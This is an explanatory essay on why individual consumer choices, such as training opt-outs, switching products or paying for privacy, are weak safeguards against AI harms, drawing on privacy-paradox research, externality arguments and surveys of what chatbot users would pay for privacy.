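# Limits of individual consumer choice as a safeguard against AI harms

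## How consumer choice is supposed to limit AI harms

Consumer choice is one of several safeguards against harms from artificial intelligence (AI). People can refuse to share data with an AI company, change a setting, pay more for a safer product, switch to a competitor or stop using AI products. American privacy policy has relied on such decisions since the late 1990s, and economists have long argued that informed buyers give companies a reason to make products safe. How much harm a person can prevent this way depends on what the decision changes and who would otherwise be harmed.

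If a woman with a free account on OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT asks it about a medical symptom, OpenAI may use the conversation to train later models unless she opts out. Sharing is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, and users can turn it off with a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". *How your data is used to improve model performance*, also from OpenAI, describes what happens if she does. OpenAI keeps her new conversations out of training, and her saved chats stay in her history. If she later clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation around it.

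Changing the setting could stop a later model from repeating something she types afterwards. It doesn't stop a thief from breaking into her account and reading the chats she kept, and it doesn't make the answer about her symptom more accurate. If a swindler uses the same chatbot to write to her neighbour, who has never opened ChatGPT, the letter will be just as convincing, because the model learned to write from an enormous number of other people.

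Her decision was a data choice, meaning a decision to share, withhold or delete data, or to change a setting that governs its use. If she had cancelled her account or paid for a more private service, she would have made a product choice, meaning a decision to buy, pay more for, switch from or stop using an AI product. One kind of choice can replace the other. OpenAI does not train on content from its business plans unless the customer agrees, so a company that buys ChatGPT Enterprise gets through its purchase the protection that the woman had to find in a settings menu.

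The difference between those two customers is the default, meaning what happens to a person's data if they do nothing. Under an opt-out rule, companies use the data unless the person objects, while an opt-in rule lets them use it only if the person agrees.

### The reasoning behind notice and choice

American privacy law relies on an approach called notice and choice. A company posts a notice of what it does with personal data. Customers can object to some of those uses or take their business elsewhere, and the law treats those who do neither as having consented. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) traces the approach to the late 1990s, when websites began to post privacy notices voluntarily. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave the notices some force by treating broken privacy promises as a deceptive trade practice. In 1999 Congress applied the approach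 to financial institutions by requiring them to give customers a notice and let them opt out of some data sharing.

*Privacy Online*, an FTC staff report to Congress (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998), laid out the reasoning while the approach was new. In the report, notice comes first because people can't make an informed decision about disclosing data without knowing what the recipient will do with it. Choice then covers secondary uses, which go beyond what the transaction needs, such as adding a shopper to a mailing list or selling the address to another firm. The internet seemed to make choice easy, since a customer could click a box. Landesberg and colleagues also expected companies to benefit, because shoppers who trusted websites with their information would buy more online. They judged the industry's own efforts inadequate so far, but outside children's privacy they still looked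 to self-regulation, with stronger incentives.

European law sets a different default. When a company relies on consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the person must give it by an affirmative act such as ticking a box, and silence does not count. Both systems leave the decision to the individual, and Solove thinks both fail because people can rarely understand what they are agreeing to and cannot keep up with the number of requests. Yet Solove would not abolish consent. Some people want to trade their data for discounts or let an app track their location in return for a service, and a government that decided in advance which uses to allow would overrule them. The best argument for leaving the matter to individuals is that people differ in what they want and know their own wishes better than a regulator does.

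*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out the economic argument for product choice, which extends the same idea from privacy to safety. If companies know how safe their products are and buyers can find out, either before release or by watching what goes wrong afterwards, buyers who prefer safety will avoid unsafe products or pay less for them. Companies that make unsafe products also lose reputation and risk lawsuits and new regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years therefore has a reason to spend money on safety even if it cares only about profit. In a well-functioning market where everyone has perfect information about expected harm, it would spend the amount that is best for society.

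However, a company has to earn back what it spends on safety. Askell and colleagues list testing, data curation and research into social effects among the expenses, along with the possible loss of a head start over competitors. If customers do not reward the extra work, a profit-seeking company has less reason to do it.

The market signal is even weaker for data choices. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, point out that there is no market where a person can simply buy privacy. People have a right to refuse consent, but no price forms, so a company can see that someone objected but not how strongly.

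### Four conditions for a choice to reduce a harm

For any of this to protect someone, four things have to be true at once:

1. The person knows about the possible harm and cares enough to act.
2. An effective option exists, such as a setting that works or a safer product within reach.
3. Using the option changes what the company holds, what it can infer or what it builds.
4. Enough of the harm depends on that change.

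The knowledge consumers need is hard to get. Airline passengers cannot judge the safety of aviation software for themselves, and Askell and colleagues expect buyers of complex AI systems to be in the same position, partly because even specialists struggle to explain a neural network's decisions. Consumers who care about a harm may also fail to act on it, as people often do less to protect their privacy than their stated concern would suggest.

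If buyers cannot judge quality, better products can also disappear from the market. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore illustrate this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a town where 50 good used cars, worth $2,000 each, are for sale alongside 50 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price, so the good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $1,000. Anderson and Moore say the same reasoning applies to software, where buyers cannot see how secure a program is and so will not pay extra for security, which gives sellers little reason to provide it. An AI company that spends heavily on safety has the same problem unless it can prove to customers that its product is safer.

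Even a well-informed person with a real option may change very little. A company may already hold the data, as with the woman's saved chats. It may also use other data, including other people's, to infer what a person hasn't disclosed. For example, a firm can guess a customer's age from the habits of customers whose ages it knows, so one person's disclosure can expose another. One user also has little influence on what the company builds, because their conversations are a tiny part of what a large model learns from and their subscription is a tiny part of revenue. The product changes only when many people act, or when the company expects them to.

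A person's choice can meet the first three conditions and still fail the last, because the change it makes may address a different harm. When the woman turned off training, OpenAI stopped training on her new conversations. But a thief who gets into her account can still read her stored chats, which are there whether or not OpenAI trains on them.

### Who bears the harm

The case for consumer choice is strongest when the harm falls on the person who chose the AI. If an AI assistant gives its user bad financial advice, the user loses money and has a strong reason to look for a better assistant.

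Other harms fall on fellow users. A security flaw in a chatbot exposes all its customers, so anyone who pushes the company to fix it, by complaining or leaving, also helps the other customers, who don't have to do anything themselves.

Harm can also reach people who never used the product. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. When an AI system hurts someone other than the customer who chose it, the result is third-party harm, which economists would call an externality, a side effect of a deal on people outside it. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that no contract between two parties can absorb a harm to a third.

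Scholars disagree about which harms count as externalities, meaning harms that fall outside the deal between buyer and seller. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes two positions from an FTC workshop on the data economy. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, counts only harm to bystanders or to society. On that view, customers who pay a higher price because a seller has profiled them have simply made a bad deal. His model case of an externality is the fitness app Strava, where soldiers' running routes revealed the locations of secret military bases. The economist Alessandro Acquisti also includes price discrimination and poor purchases steered by advertising. The disagreement matters for what consumer choice can do, because a customer can refuse a bad deal, but a careful runner can't protect a base whose location other runners have already revealed.

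Society at large bears the most diffuse harms. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes these from the sum of individual losses, using the example of a face recognition system that is biased against people of colour. Each person the system wrongly singles out suffers an individual harm, and together those people suffer a collective one. The system also harms everyone else, including people it never scans, because they have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha then imagines a person who reads, understands and agrees to a privacy notice. If a political campaign uses the resulting data to manipulate voters, that person's fully informed consent does not protect the voters or the election. The companies involved may not have broken any rule. *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, concerns effects on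 society that build up from AI systems operating lawfully.

### When a safer product is worth its price

A simple inequality connects who bears a harm to what a customer will pay to prevent it. A person who counts only their own losses will pay a premium for a safer product only if

c < s × H × d

Here c is the premium, H is the total harm if things go wrong, s is the buyer's share of that harm, and d is how much the purchase lowers the probability of the harm. For a data choice, the premium may be a lost discount, a missing feature or the time it takes to find a setting.

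Suppose a safer AI assistant costs $20 more than the ordinary one and lowers the probability of a $50,000 loss by 0.2 percentage points, so d is 0.002. If the buyer would bear the whole loss, s is 1 and the right-hand side is 1 × $50,000 × 0.002 = $100. The buyer would therefore pay the extra $20, and a buyer who dislikes risk would pay more than $100.

If the same $50,000 loss is spread evenly over a city of a million people, including the buyer, the share s falls to one in a million and the right-hand side to $0.0001. The safer assistant is as good as before and the total harm as large, but the buyer has almost no selfish reason to choose it. With d unchanged, the total harm would have to reach $10 billion for the $20 to pay off for the buyer. Anderson and Moore report a real instance of this from the economist Hal Varian, who noted in 2000 that a rational consumer might well spend $20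 to stop a virus from wrecking their own hard disk, but not to stop it from attacking someone else. The typical virus of the time attacked the website of a company such as Microsoft.

If all million residents face this decision, and each purchase prevents a separate harm of the same kind, universal purchase costs each resident $20 and saves each $100. Everyone would be $80 better off, but nobody has a selfish reason to buy, because a resident's own purchase provides only a hundredth of a cent of that $100 and other people's purchases provide the rest. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the same pattern. Each member of a group has an incentive not to contribute when the member's benefit depends mainly on what others do, contributing costs the member more than it returns, and one member's decision barely affects what others decide.

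People do care about strangers, and the inequality can account for that. If a buyer weighs other people's losses at 1% of their own, the safer assistant is worth about $1 to them. The weight would have to reach 20% for the $20 premium to seem worthwhile. Some customers may care that much, and a company deciding how much to spend on safety needs to know how many do.

The assumption about d can also fail. In the example, each purchase lowers the risk by itself, as buying a safer car does. But many AI harms depend on what a company builds for everyone, and one customer leaving doesn't change that unless it happens to tip the company's decision. In those cases, d is close to zero for each buyer, however large H is. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argues that privacy costs and benefits make more sense added up across society than weighed by each person alone.

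According to Ostrom, the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that rational, self-interested people will not act for their common interest unless their group is quite small or coercion or "some other special device" makes them do so. A popular AI product has millions of customers, and the people it can harm may outnumber its customers.

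## The gap between privacy concern and privacy behaviour

Many people say in surveys that they worry about what companies know about them, then hand over that same information for a small reward or for nothing. Researchers call this gap the privacy paradox. It weakens consumer choice as a safeguard because companies mostly see what customers do, and a customer who worries but shares data looks the same as one who never worried.

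*Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015), a review, traces the term "privacy paradox" to work by Brown in 2001 and by Norberg and colleagues in 2007. In the 2007 paper, Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne asked students which personal information they would be willing to disclose. Weeks later, a market researcher asked the same students for that information, and they disclosed significantly more than they had said they would. The groups were small, but the study compared each student's behaviour with their own earlier answers. This avoids a problem with survey evidence, that the people who worry about privacy may not be the people who share their information.

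Rewards do not fully explain the gap between privacy concern and behaviour. Norberg and Horne (2007) pointed out in *Privacy attitudes and privacy-related behavior* that people who dislike giving out personal information will disclose it for no apparent benefit. They suspected that attribution, or how people explain to themselves why something is happening, plays a crucial role.

### The MIT digital currency experiment

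A larger test came in 2014, when a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to spread Bitcoin among students by offering every undergraduate $100 of it, and 3,108 signed up. The economist Susan Athey of Stanford, with Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker of MIT, built randomised trials into the sign-up process. They circulated their results in 2017, and the final version was published as *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026).

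In one trial, researchers asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered a randomly chosen half of the students a pizza to share in return. Students could protect a friend by typing an invalid address, but the pizza offer sharply reduced the share who did so.

Another trial concerned the students' own data. To hold Bitcoin they needed a digital wallet, a program that stores and sends the currency, and the wallets differed in how much data they exposed to companies, the public and the government. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and students tended to adopt those near the top, often against their stated privacy preferences. Since the order gave no information about the wallets, it can have mattered only because reading down a list takes a little effort.

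Students who saw reassuring text about privacy protection became less likely to avoid surveillance, even though the text was irrelevant to their decision. Giving them more information about the real trade-offs did not make them any less likely to go against their stated preferences. Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people seem unwilling to take "expensive actions or even very small actions" for privacy, though they express frustration at losing it.

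Because what each student saw was assigned at random, the pizza and the list order must have caused the differences. It is less clear what the pizza result shows about privacy. The addresses belonged to friends, so students who gave them away lost almost no privacy of their own, and even someone who guards their own data closely could have taken the pizza without contradicting themselves. The wallet result is better evidence of a paradox because it involved the students' own data. Even so, these were undergraduates at one technical university, and they may have trusted a scheme on their own campus more than they would trust a company.

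### Whether the gap is a paradox at all

In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021), Solove argues that there is no paradox, because surveys and behaviour measure different things. Survey questions are about privacy in general, while a decision to give a shop an email address involves one fact, one recipient and one set of risks. A woman who describes a symptom to a chatbot may value privacy highly but think the company is unlikely to use that information to harm her. Her behaviour shows how she judges one risk, and Solove calls it a leap in logic to infer from this how much she values privacy overall.

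The inference from behaviour to values matters in politics. Some commentators treat behaviour as the true measure of what people value and conclude that privacy law protects something people would give up for a small reward. Others reply that biases and manipulative design distort behaviour, which makes it a poor guide. Solove accepts much of the second view but thinks that even undistorted choices would not reveal how much people value privacy in general.

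Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Its defenders argue that people give something up when they choose a product, but not when they tell a survey-taker that privacy matters. They add that a single disclosure may reveal little, but someone who shares in one situation after another has shown a pattern, and sellers have little other evidence of what people want. Part of Solove's objection also doesn't apply to the 2007 experiment, because the students first answered questions about the same specific items that the market researcher later requested.

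The best evidence on this side comes from Alipay, a Chinese payment app on which outside companies run small programs that ask for users' data. *Data Privacy and Digital Demand* compares users' survey answers with records of the permissions they granted. Users who said they worried more about privacy did not grant fewer permissions. They also tended to benefit more from the programs, which suggests that worry grows with use. On this account, people can be sincerely concerned about privacy and still have good reason to share their data, because those with the most to lose from sharing also benefit the most from it.

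The wallet choices are harder to interpret as revealed preferences. If the order of a list changes what people pick, the same student could appear to prefer privacy on one list and convenience on another. Many of the students swayed by list order may have been close to indifferent, but the choices often clashed with what students had said they wanted, so at least some probably had a real preference.

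This debate matters less for judging consumer choice as a safeguard. Customers may share their data because they judge the risk to be small or because the first option was easiest, but in both cases the company gets the data and loses no business.

### Concern and disclosure among chatbot users

People type things into chatbots that they might not put in an email. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US residents who used ChatGPT for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Respondents considered chatbot conversations more sensitive than emails and social media posts but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls, with 82% rating them sensitive or highly sensitive. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, respondents averaged 63.6 when asked whether they had privacy concerns about their ChatGPT conversations and 40.0 when asked whether their chats would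 stay private. Yet 47% had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, 35% for personal finances, 27% for mental health support and 13% for legal guidance.

If 82% call the chats sensitive and 47% discuss health, at least 29% do both. That alone is not inconsistent, since people can regard their medical history as private and still describe it to a doctor. The survey recorded topics but did not check whether people included their names or other identifying details.

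Tran and colleagues also asked what people would trade. Respondents rated how willing they would be to let a chatbot use four kinds of data, in return either for more personalised answers or for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. The averages, on the same 100-point scale, were:

| Data the chatbot could use | For personalised answers | For the $200 subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
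| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |
| Device data and apps | 21.4 | 26.7 |

People were willing to let the chatbot reuse data it already had, but not to open their inboxes to it. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies building AI agents, which act on a user's behalf and need access to such data, should not count on users to grant it. This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, because participants were predicting how they would respond to hypothetical offers, and the students in the 2007 experiment disclosed more than they had predicted.

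The other part of the survey tested Solove's point about context, though it was not designed to. Each respondent judged 30 short scenarios in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied who received the data, where the recipient was, what it wanted the data for, which conversations it got, whether the user knew, and whether anyone had anonymised the chats or removed personal details. They detected no difference between recipients, or between purposes such as advertising and research. If people weigh specific risks, an insurance company should alarm them more than a hospital.

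Knowledge and data handling made a small difference. Participants rated scenarios in which the user never learned of the collection about 4 points less appropriate than those in which the company asked first. They rated telling users nearly as appropriate as asking them. Even the most protective version, with consent, anonymised chats and personal details removed, scored only about 41 out of 100, below the neutral midpoint. Participants who read 30 similar paragraphs with seven changing details may have fallen back on general distrust, so this is weak evidence against Solove. It does suggest that many users consider the collection inappropriate by default and use the product anyway.

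A second US survey found the same unease and similarly modest plans to act on it. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) surveyed 267 chatbot users, recruited through social media and personal contacts, who were younger and better educated than the US population. About 61% felt uncomfortable or very uncomfortable sharing personal data with a chatbot. About 41% thought they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, and another 30% were neutral. This survey also measured intentions, and the share who actually open the settings menu is probably lower.

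In August 2025, Mollaeefar and Ranise collected 102,627 chatbot conversations that users had shared through a link and search engines had indexed (*Chatbot Confessions*, 2026). They searched the users' messages for private details such as email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers. In longer conversations, 60% of these disclosures came in the last quarter of the conversation. The researchers suggest that people lose sight of privacy as a conversation deepens. The tasks themselves may explain some of this pattern, since someone drafting a letter with a chatbot may add the address at the end. Users who publish a link to a chat may also be less careful than most.

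A more recent study, *The privacy paradox of LLMs* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), examined a different danger, that a model will reveal personal details it picked up in training. The researchers first showed that attackers could extract email addresses and phone numbers from popular language models with high success rates. They then interviewed 20 people and surveyed 204. Participants were strongly concerned about such leaks and had little idea where training data came from. They kept using the models because they found them useful, often with what the researchers call privacy cynicism. This contradicts their concern less than it seems to, because quitting chatbots would not remove a phone number that a model has already learned.

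### Why concern does not become action

People are selective about which personal information they are willing to share, and they would have no reason to be if they did not care about privacy. The pizza result fits the view that they care little and express concern only to be polite to the survey-taker, but this selectivity does not. In the survey by Gumusel and colleagues, 95% of respondents were reluctant to share credit card numbers and 91% social security numbers, compared with 29% for income and 11% for education. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) cites earlier findings that users of conversational agents share health and lifestyle details while holding back direct identifiers.

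A lack of information explains more of the gap. Respondents in the same survey rated how far they read chatbots' privacy policies at 2.4 on a five-point scale, and how well informed they felt at 2.3. Even people who read the policies carefully would miss part of the risk. In *Beyond PII* (Wang and Feamster, 2026), 240 US participants judged what a language model could infer about a writer from snippets of ordinary text, and did only a little better than chance. They seldom succeeded in rewriting the snippets to block the inference. In research from 2026, knowledge also predicted protective action better than concern did. But the MIT students could see the trade-offs and still went against their own preferences, so a lack of information cannot be the whole explanation.

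Discounting may also explain the gap. The economists Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags have argued that people give too little weight to later harms, especially when the reward is immediate. This alone could make people act differently from what they say. Suppose a feature is worth $2 to someone, sharing data to get it carries an expected harm of $3 next year, and the person counts anything in the future at half its value. Asked in a survey about a decision next month, the person compares $1 with $1.50 and honestly intends to refuse. When the offer arrives, the $2 is immediate and only the harm is halved, so the person compares $2 with $1.50 and accepts. Discounting fits the pizza example well, but not the people Norberg and Horne described, who disclosed data for no apparent benefit.

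Interfaces steer people too. The wallet experiment isolates this effect because the lists differed only in their order. Chatbots add another form of steering. According to *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, people attribute humanlike understanding to a system that talks like a person, and share more with it as a result. The paper also mentions dark patterns, which are designs that push users towards choices that serve the company.

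Other people care and know the risks but think they have already lost. Their resignation is hard to tell from indifference, since both lead to doing nothing, but it shows in what they say about companies. Respondents to Gumusel and colleagues rated their confidence that chatbots handle their data responsibly at 2.0 out of 5 on average, and Cheng and colleagues heard similar cynicism in interviews. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) analysed public comments on a case in which AI search tools had compiled information about students without permission, and found that helplessness was a recurring theme. The post had drawn 2,159 comments, though people who comment on an alarming story are likely to be more upset than most.

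Resignation may also be an accurate view of the situation. Suppose someone would pay $5 to keep a phone number from an advertiser, but there is a 95% chance that the advertiser will get it anyway from a friend's address book. Refusing to share the number then has only a 5% chance of keeping it private, which makes refusing worth 25 cents. If refusing means filling in a two-minute form, it is sensible to skip it, and an observer who concluded that the person values the number's privacy at 25 cents would be too low by a factor of 20. None of the studies of chatbot users separates people who have worked this out from people who have given up. The Alipay evidence counts against resignation as a general explanation, because the worried users there were getting more out of the programs.

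No single explanation fits all these findings. Discounting and effort explain the MIT results well. Ignorance matters most where the risk comes from what can be inferred from data, and futility matters most where others already hold the data.

### What each explanation means for policy

Better notices could give people information they lack, but they look weak as a protection. They have some value as a courtesy, since Tran and colleagues found that users rate data sharing as more acceptable when they know about it. But the MIT students did not choose more privately when they had more information, and irrelevant reassurance made them less careful. Companies write their own notices and have good reason to reassure users. A notice at sign-up also comes long before the end of a long conversation, where Mollaeefar and Ranise found most of the disclosures. They recommend warnings that appear as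 the user types and a scan for private details before anyone shares a chat, which could help people who would hold back if they noticed what they were revealing.

Discounting, effort and steering are reasons to set better defaults, since a protective default requires no action at the moment of temptation and most people leave defaults unchanged. The calculation above also suggests letting people decide ahead of time, with a standing instruction that covers later requests, because people choose more cautiously when the reward is not immediate. Good defaults can still be hard to set. *Designing Privacy Choice in Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* surveyed 486 people and interviewed 16 about chatbots that connect to other services. Participants sometimes trusted outside services more with personalisation, but when data went to outsiders, they felt more in control within one company's own services.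 A single switch for "sharing" would fit neither preference. Defaults also govern only what a company does with a conversation, not what a frightened user chooses to type.

If people care little about privacy, most of these remedies are unnecessary, and strict rules would take away deals that customers like. The Alipay users who worried most about privacy also gained most from sharing data, so banning the programs would have especially hurt them. Solove's worry about overruling such people is weaker when the deal harms someone else.

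Resignation and futility are reasons to favour rules that do not depend on individual action, such as limits on what a company may collect, infer or keep. Neither a notice nor a default on their own account can help someone whose number is already in a friend's address book. The friends of the MIT students were in a similar position. Nobody offered them an incentive, a notice or a setting, so only a rule about what the recipient could do with their addresses would have protected them. Solove argues on different grounds that the law should regulate how companies use, store and pass on data.

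## What people would pay for privacy in AI products

Economists measure the value of privacy by willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for a protection they lack, and willingness to accept, the least they would take to give up a protection they have. In experiments, people ask for much more to give up privacy than they would pay to get it, although textbook theory predicts that the two amounts will be nearly equal. In theory, someone who values private chats with an AI assistant at $5 a month would pay up to $5 to get them or, if they already had them, give them up for anything above $5.

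### How researchers put a price on privacy

The most direct way to measure what people would pay for privacy is to offer them two products that differ only in privacy and price, and see which one they buy with their own money. This gives a limit instead of an exact figure, since a shopper who refuses to pay €1 extra might have paid 50 cents or nothing.

Incentivised bids give an exact figure for what a person would pay. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, asked participants for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants. The researchers picked one assistant at random and compared the bid for it with the cost of providing the service. Participants who bid at least that much got the subscription at cost, and the rest paid nothing and got no subscription.

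Under these rules, a bid determines whether participants buy but not the price, so they do best by bidding exactly what the product is worth to them. Suppose a subscription is worth $8 to a participant and costs $6 to provide. A bid of $8 buys it for $6, but with a bid of $5 the participant doesn't get it, even though it is worth $2 more to them than the price. If it costs $9 to provide, a bid of $10 makes the participant pay $9 for something worth $8 to them.

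Choice experiments can value features that no company sells separately. Participants choose between plans whose prices and features the researchers vary independently. A statistical model called a conditional logit then gives each plan a score,

V = b × feature + p × price

where b is the effect of having the feature and p, which is negative, is the effect of one more dollar. The model predicts that people choose plan j with probability exp(V_j) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the plans on offer. Dividing b by the size of p turns the feature into dollars. If a privacy feature adds 0.6 to the score and each dollar subtracts 0.1, the feature is worth $6 a month, because a plan that has it and costs $6 more gets the same score as one without it.

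Participants in such experiments usually make hypothetical choices, so they can overstate what they would pay without spending any money. Tan, Sharif and colleagues (2018) note in *Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations* that earlier researchers had trouble eliciting real valuations this way.

### Paying for privacy in a shop

*Unwillingness to pay for privacy* (Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch, 2010) reports an experiment in which 225 students in Berlin could buy a DVD from one of two online stores. Both stores required a name, a postal address and an email address. The "Frankfurt" store also required the buyer's full date of birth and monthly income, while the "Cologne" store asked for a year of birth and a favourite colour. The order forms were side by side, so choosing the more private store took no extra time. The students paid with their own money, minus a €7 subsidy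 at either store.

When Frankfurt was €1 cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it, which suggests that most students valued the extra privacy at less than €1. Even when prices were equal, 15 bought from Frankfurt and 17 from Cologne. Eight of the 15 Frankfurt buyers said afterwards that they were less willing to reveal their income than their favourite colour, and all 13 who gave a view on the store's privacy practices were dissatisfied. Of all participants, 75% said they had a very strong interest in data protection.

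Beresford and colleagues conclude that either the complaints carry no information or the students' choices did not reveal their preferences. But the equal-price result is imprecise because it comes from only 32 buyers. The true share who would choose Cologne could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%, so a moderate preference for privacy is still possible.

Shoppers have paid a little more for privacy when it was easier to see. According to a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper by one of the DVD experimenters, a 2007 study at Carnegie Mellon University found that people would spend about $0.60 extra to buy from a privacy-friendly retailer. The study used a product search engine that prominently displayed privacy ratings of up to four stars. The DVD forms had no ratings, and the experimenters deliberately avoided drawing attention to privacy. A company that offers better privacy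 may therefore earn nothing for it unless customers notice the difference when choosing.

### The gap between paying and accepting

*What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) compared what people would pay to protect data with what they would accept to reveal the same data. At a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, 349 women took a short survey, and 92% of them came back to collect a gift card for it. The two kinds of card were an anonymous $10 card and a $12 card that would let the researchers link the shopper's name to her purchases.

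Some women received the anonymous $10 card first and could swap it for the identified $12 card. Others started with the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one. Both groups had the same two options, but 52.1% of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the identified card gave up $2 for anonymity. Two more groups chose without first receiving either card. In those groups, 42.2% picked the anonymous card when it was described first and 26.7% when it was described second, though the effect of order was only marginally significant.

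To express this as a ratio, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that everyone who chose anonymity valued it at $2 and that everyone else valued it at nothing. The average value was then about $1.04 among women who started with the anonymous card and $0.19 among those who started with the identified one, a ratio of 5.47. The average ratio for ordinary goods is 2.92. The dollar amounts depend on this crude assumption, but the fivefold difference in how often the two groups chose anonymity does not.

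The usual explanation is loss aversion. People mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, so each group held on to what it had. Inertia would produce a similar result, though the researchers kept both bins of cards within arm's reach so that swapping took almost no effort. The marketing professor Shane Frederick suggested to them that people selling their privacy may quote high prices to signal that their dignity is not for sale, while buyers may offer little because they reject the idea that they weren't already entitled to full privacy.

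Winegar and Sunstein surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019). The median respondent would pay $5 a month to maintain data privacy but would demand $80 a month, 16 times as much, to allow access to personal data. Respondents also demanded more when prompted to think about health data than about demographic data.

The $80 is probably inflated, because survey respondents don't lose a sale by asking too much. People ask for less in other settings. In *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025), people were willing to sell data from their X accounts at low prices. Willingness to sell fell by 5 to 6 percentage points when the buyer was a private company instead of a university research team. It did not change when a tool removed sensitive details before the sale.

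Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, studied 3,000 US adults and found that the price at which a person would buy a lottery barely predicted the price at which that person would sell it. If privacy works the same way, a company cannot work out what a customer would want for giving up privacy by multiplying what that customer would pay to protect it.

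### Why the gap matters for defaults

If each person valued the privacy of their data at one fixed amount, the law's default rule would affect who pays whom but not whether the company uses the data. Suppose a user's data are worth $20 a month to a company and the user values keeping them private at $10. If the company may use the data unless the user pays it not to, the user will offer at most $10, and the company will refuse and use the data. If the company must buy permission, it will offer between $10 and $20, and the user will accept and let it use the data.

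At the medians Winegar and Sunstein report, a person would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 a month to give it up. If a company earns $20 a month from that person's data and can use it by default, $5 is not enough to stop it. If the company needs permission, it can offer at most $20, so the data stay private. The default decides the outcome for any company that earns between $5 and $80 a month from a person's data.

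Online services rarely put a cash price on privacy, but Acquisti and colleagues point out that the services' defaults still place users on one side of the gap between what people would pay to gain privacy and what they would accept to give it up. A person with a free ChatGPT account has to make an effort to get protection, while an Enterprise customer would have to agree to give it up.

The gap alone does not show which default is right. A protective default leads people to keep privacy they might not have bought, and some of them miss out on a benefit they would have enjoyed. In the mall, about half the women who started with the anonymous card turned down an extra $2, while nine in ten of the other group kept the $2. Acquisti and colleagues argue that the two choices cannot both reflect people's true preferences and that their finding "may help to justify" policies that protect people from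 their own decisions. Winegar and Sunstein recommend giving both figures little or no weight, at least until someone has dealt with the biases and lack of information behind them. Darapaneni and colleagues take the gift-card result as evidence against consent, since data protection law in Europe and India assumes that people have stable preferences about their data.

The better argument for a protective default is that it is easier to reverse. People can choose to share their data later, but undoing that choice depends on the company and everyone else who received a copy deleting it.

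Research on why people sell their data cheaply supports this reasoning. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports an online field experiment that tests two explanations, temptation and uncertainty about harm. People who know that they give in to temptation should want to commit themselves in advance, while people who are unsure about the harm should want to be able to change their minds. Participants preferred flexibility, so Cofone concludes that uncertainty explains low prices more than temptation does, and recommends clearer disclosure and a right to have old data erased. The experiment counts against standing instructions that people cannot easily revise. The case for disclosure is weaker, because extra information did not make the MIT students choose more privately, but a right to erase data would help people who discover a risk only after they have shared.

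### What AI users say they would pay

The most detailed estimates of what people would pay for privacy in AI assistants come from Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. In June 2026 Zou surveyed 1,999 US adults who used AI assistants and weighted the answers to match the population of American users. Each person chose six times between two imaginary plans, and could also choose neither. The plans varied in monthly price, whether people reviewed users' conversations, whether the company trained its model on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

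| Protection | Average value per month | For non-sensitive tasks | For highly sensitive tasks | Share of choices where it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review of conversations | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 | 16% |

Price was the main reason for another 38% of choices. Because the model adds the effects of the features together, a plan with all three protections would be worth $20.63 a month more than a plan with none.

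Users valued keeping human reviewers out of their chats nearly four times as much as keeping those chats out of training. The most concerned users valued avoiding human review at more than $15 a month and avoiding training at nearly $7. A training opt-out, like the one on a personal ChatGPT account, offers the protection users valued least of the three.

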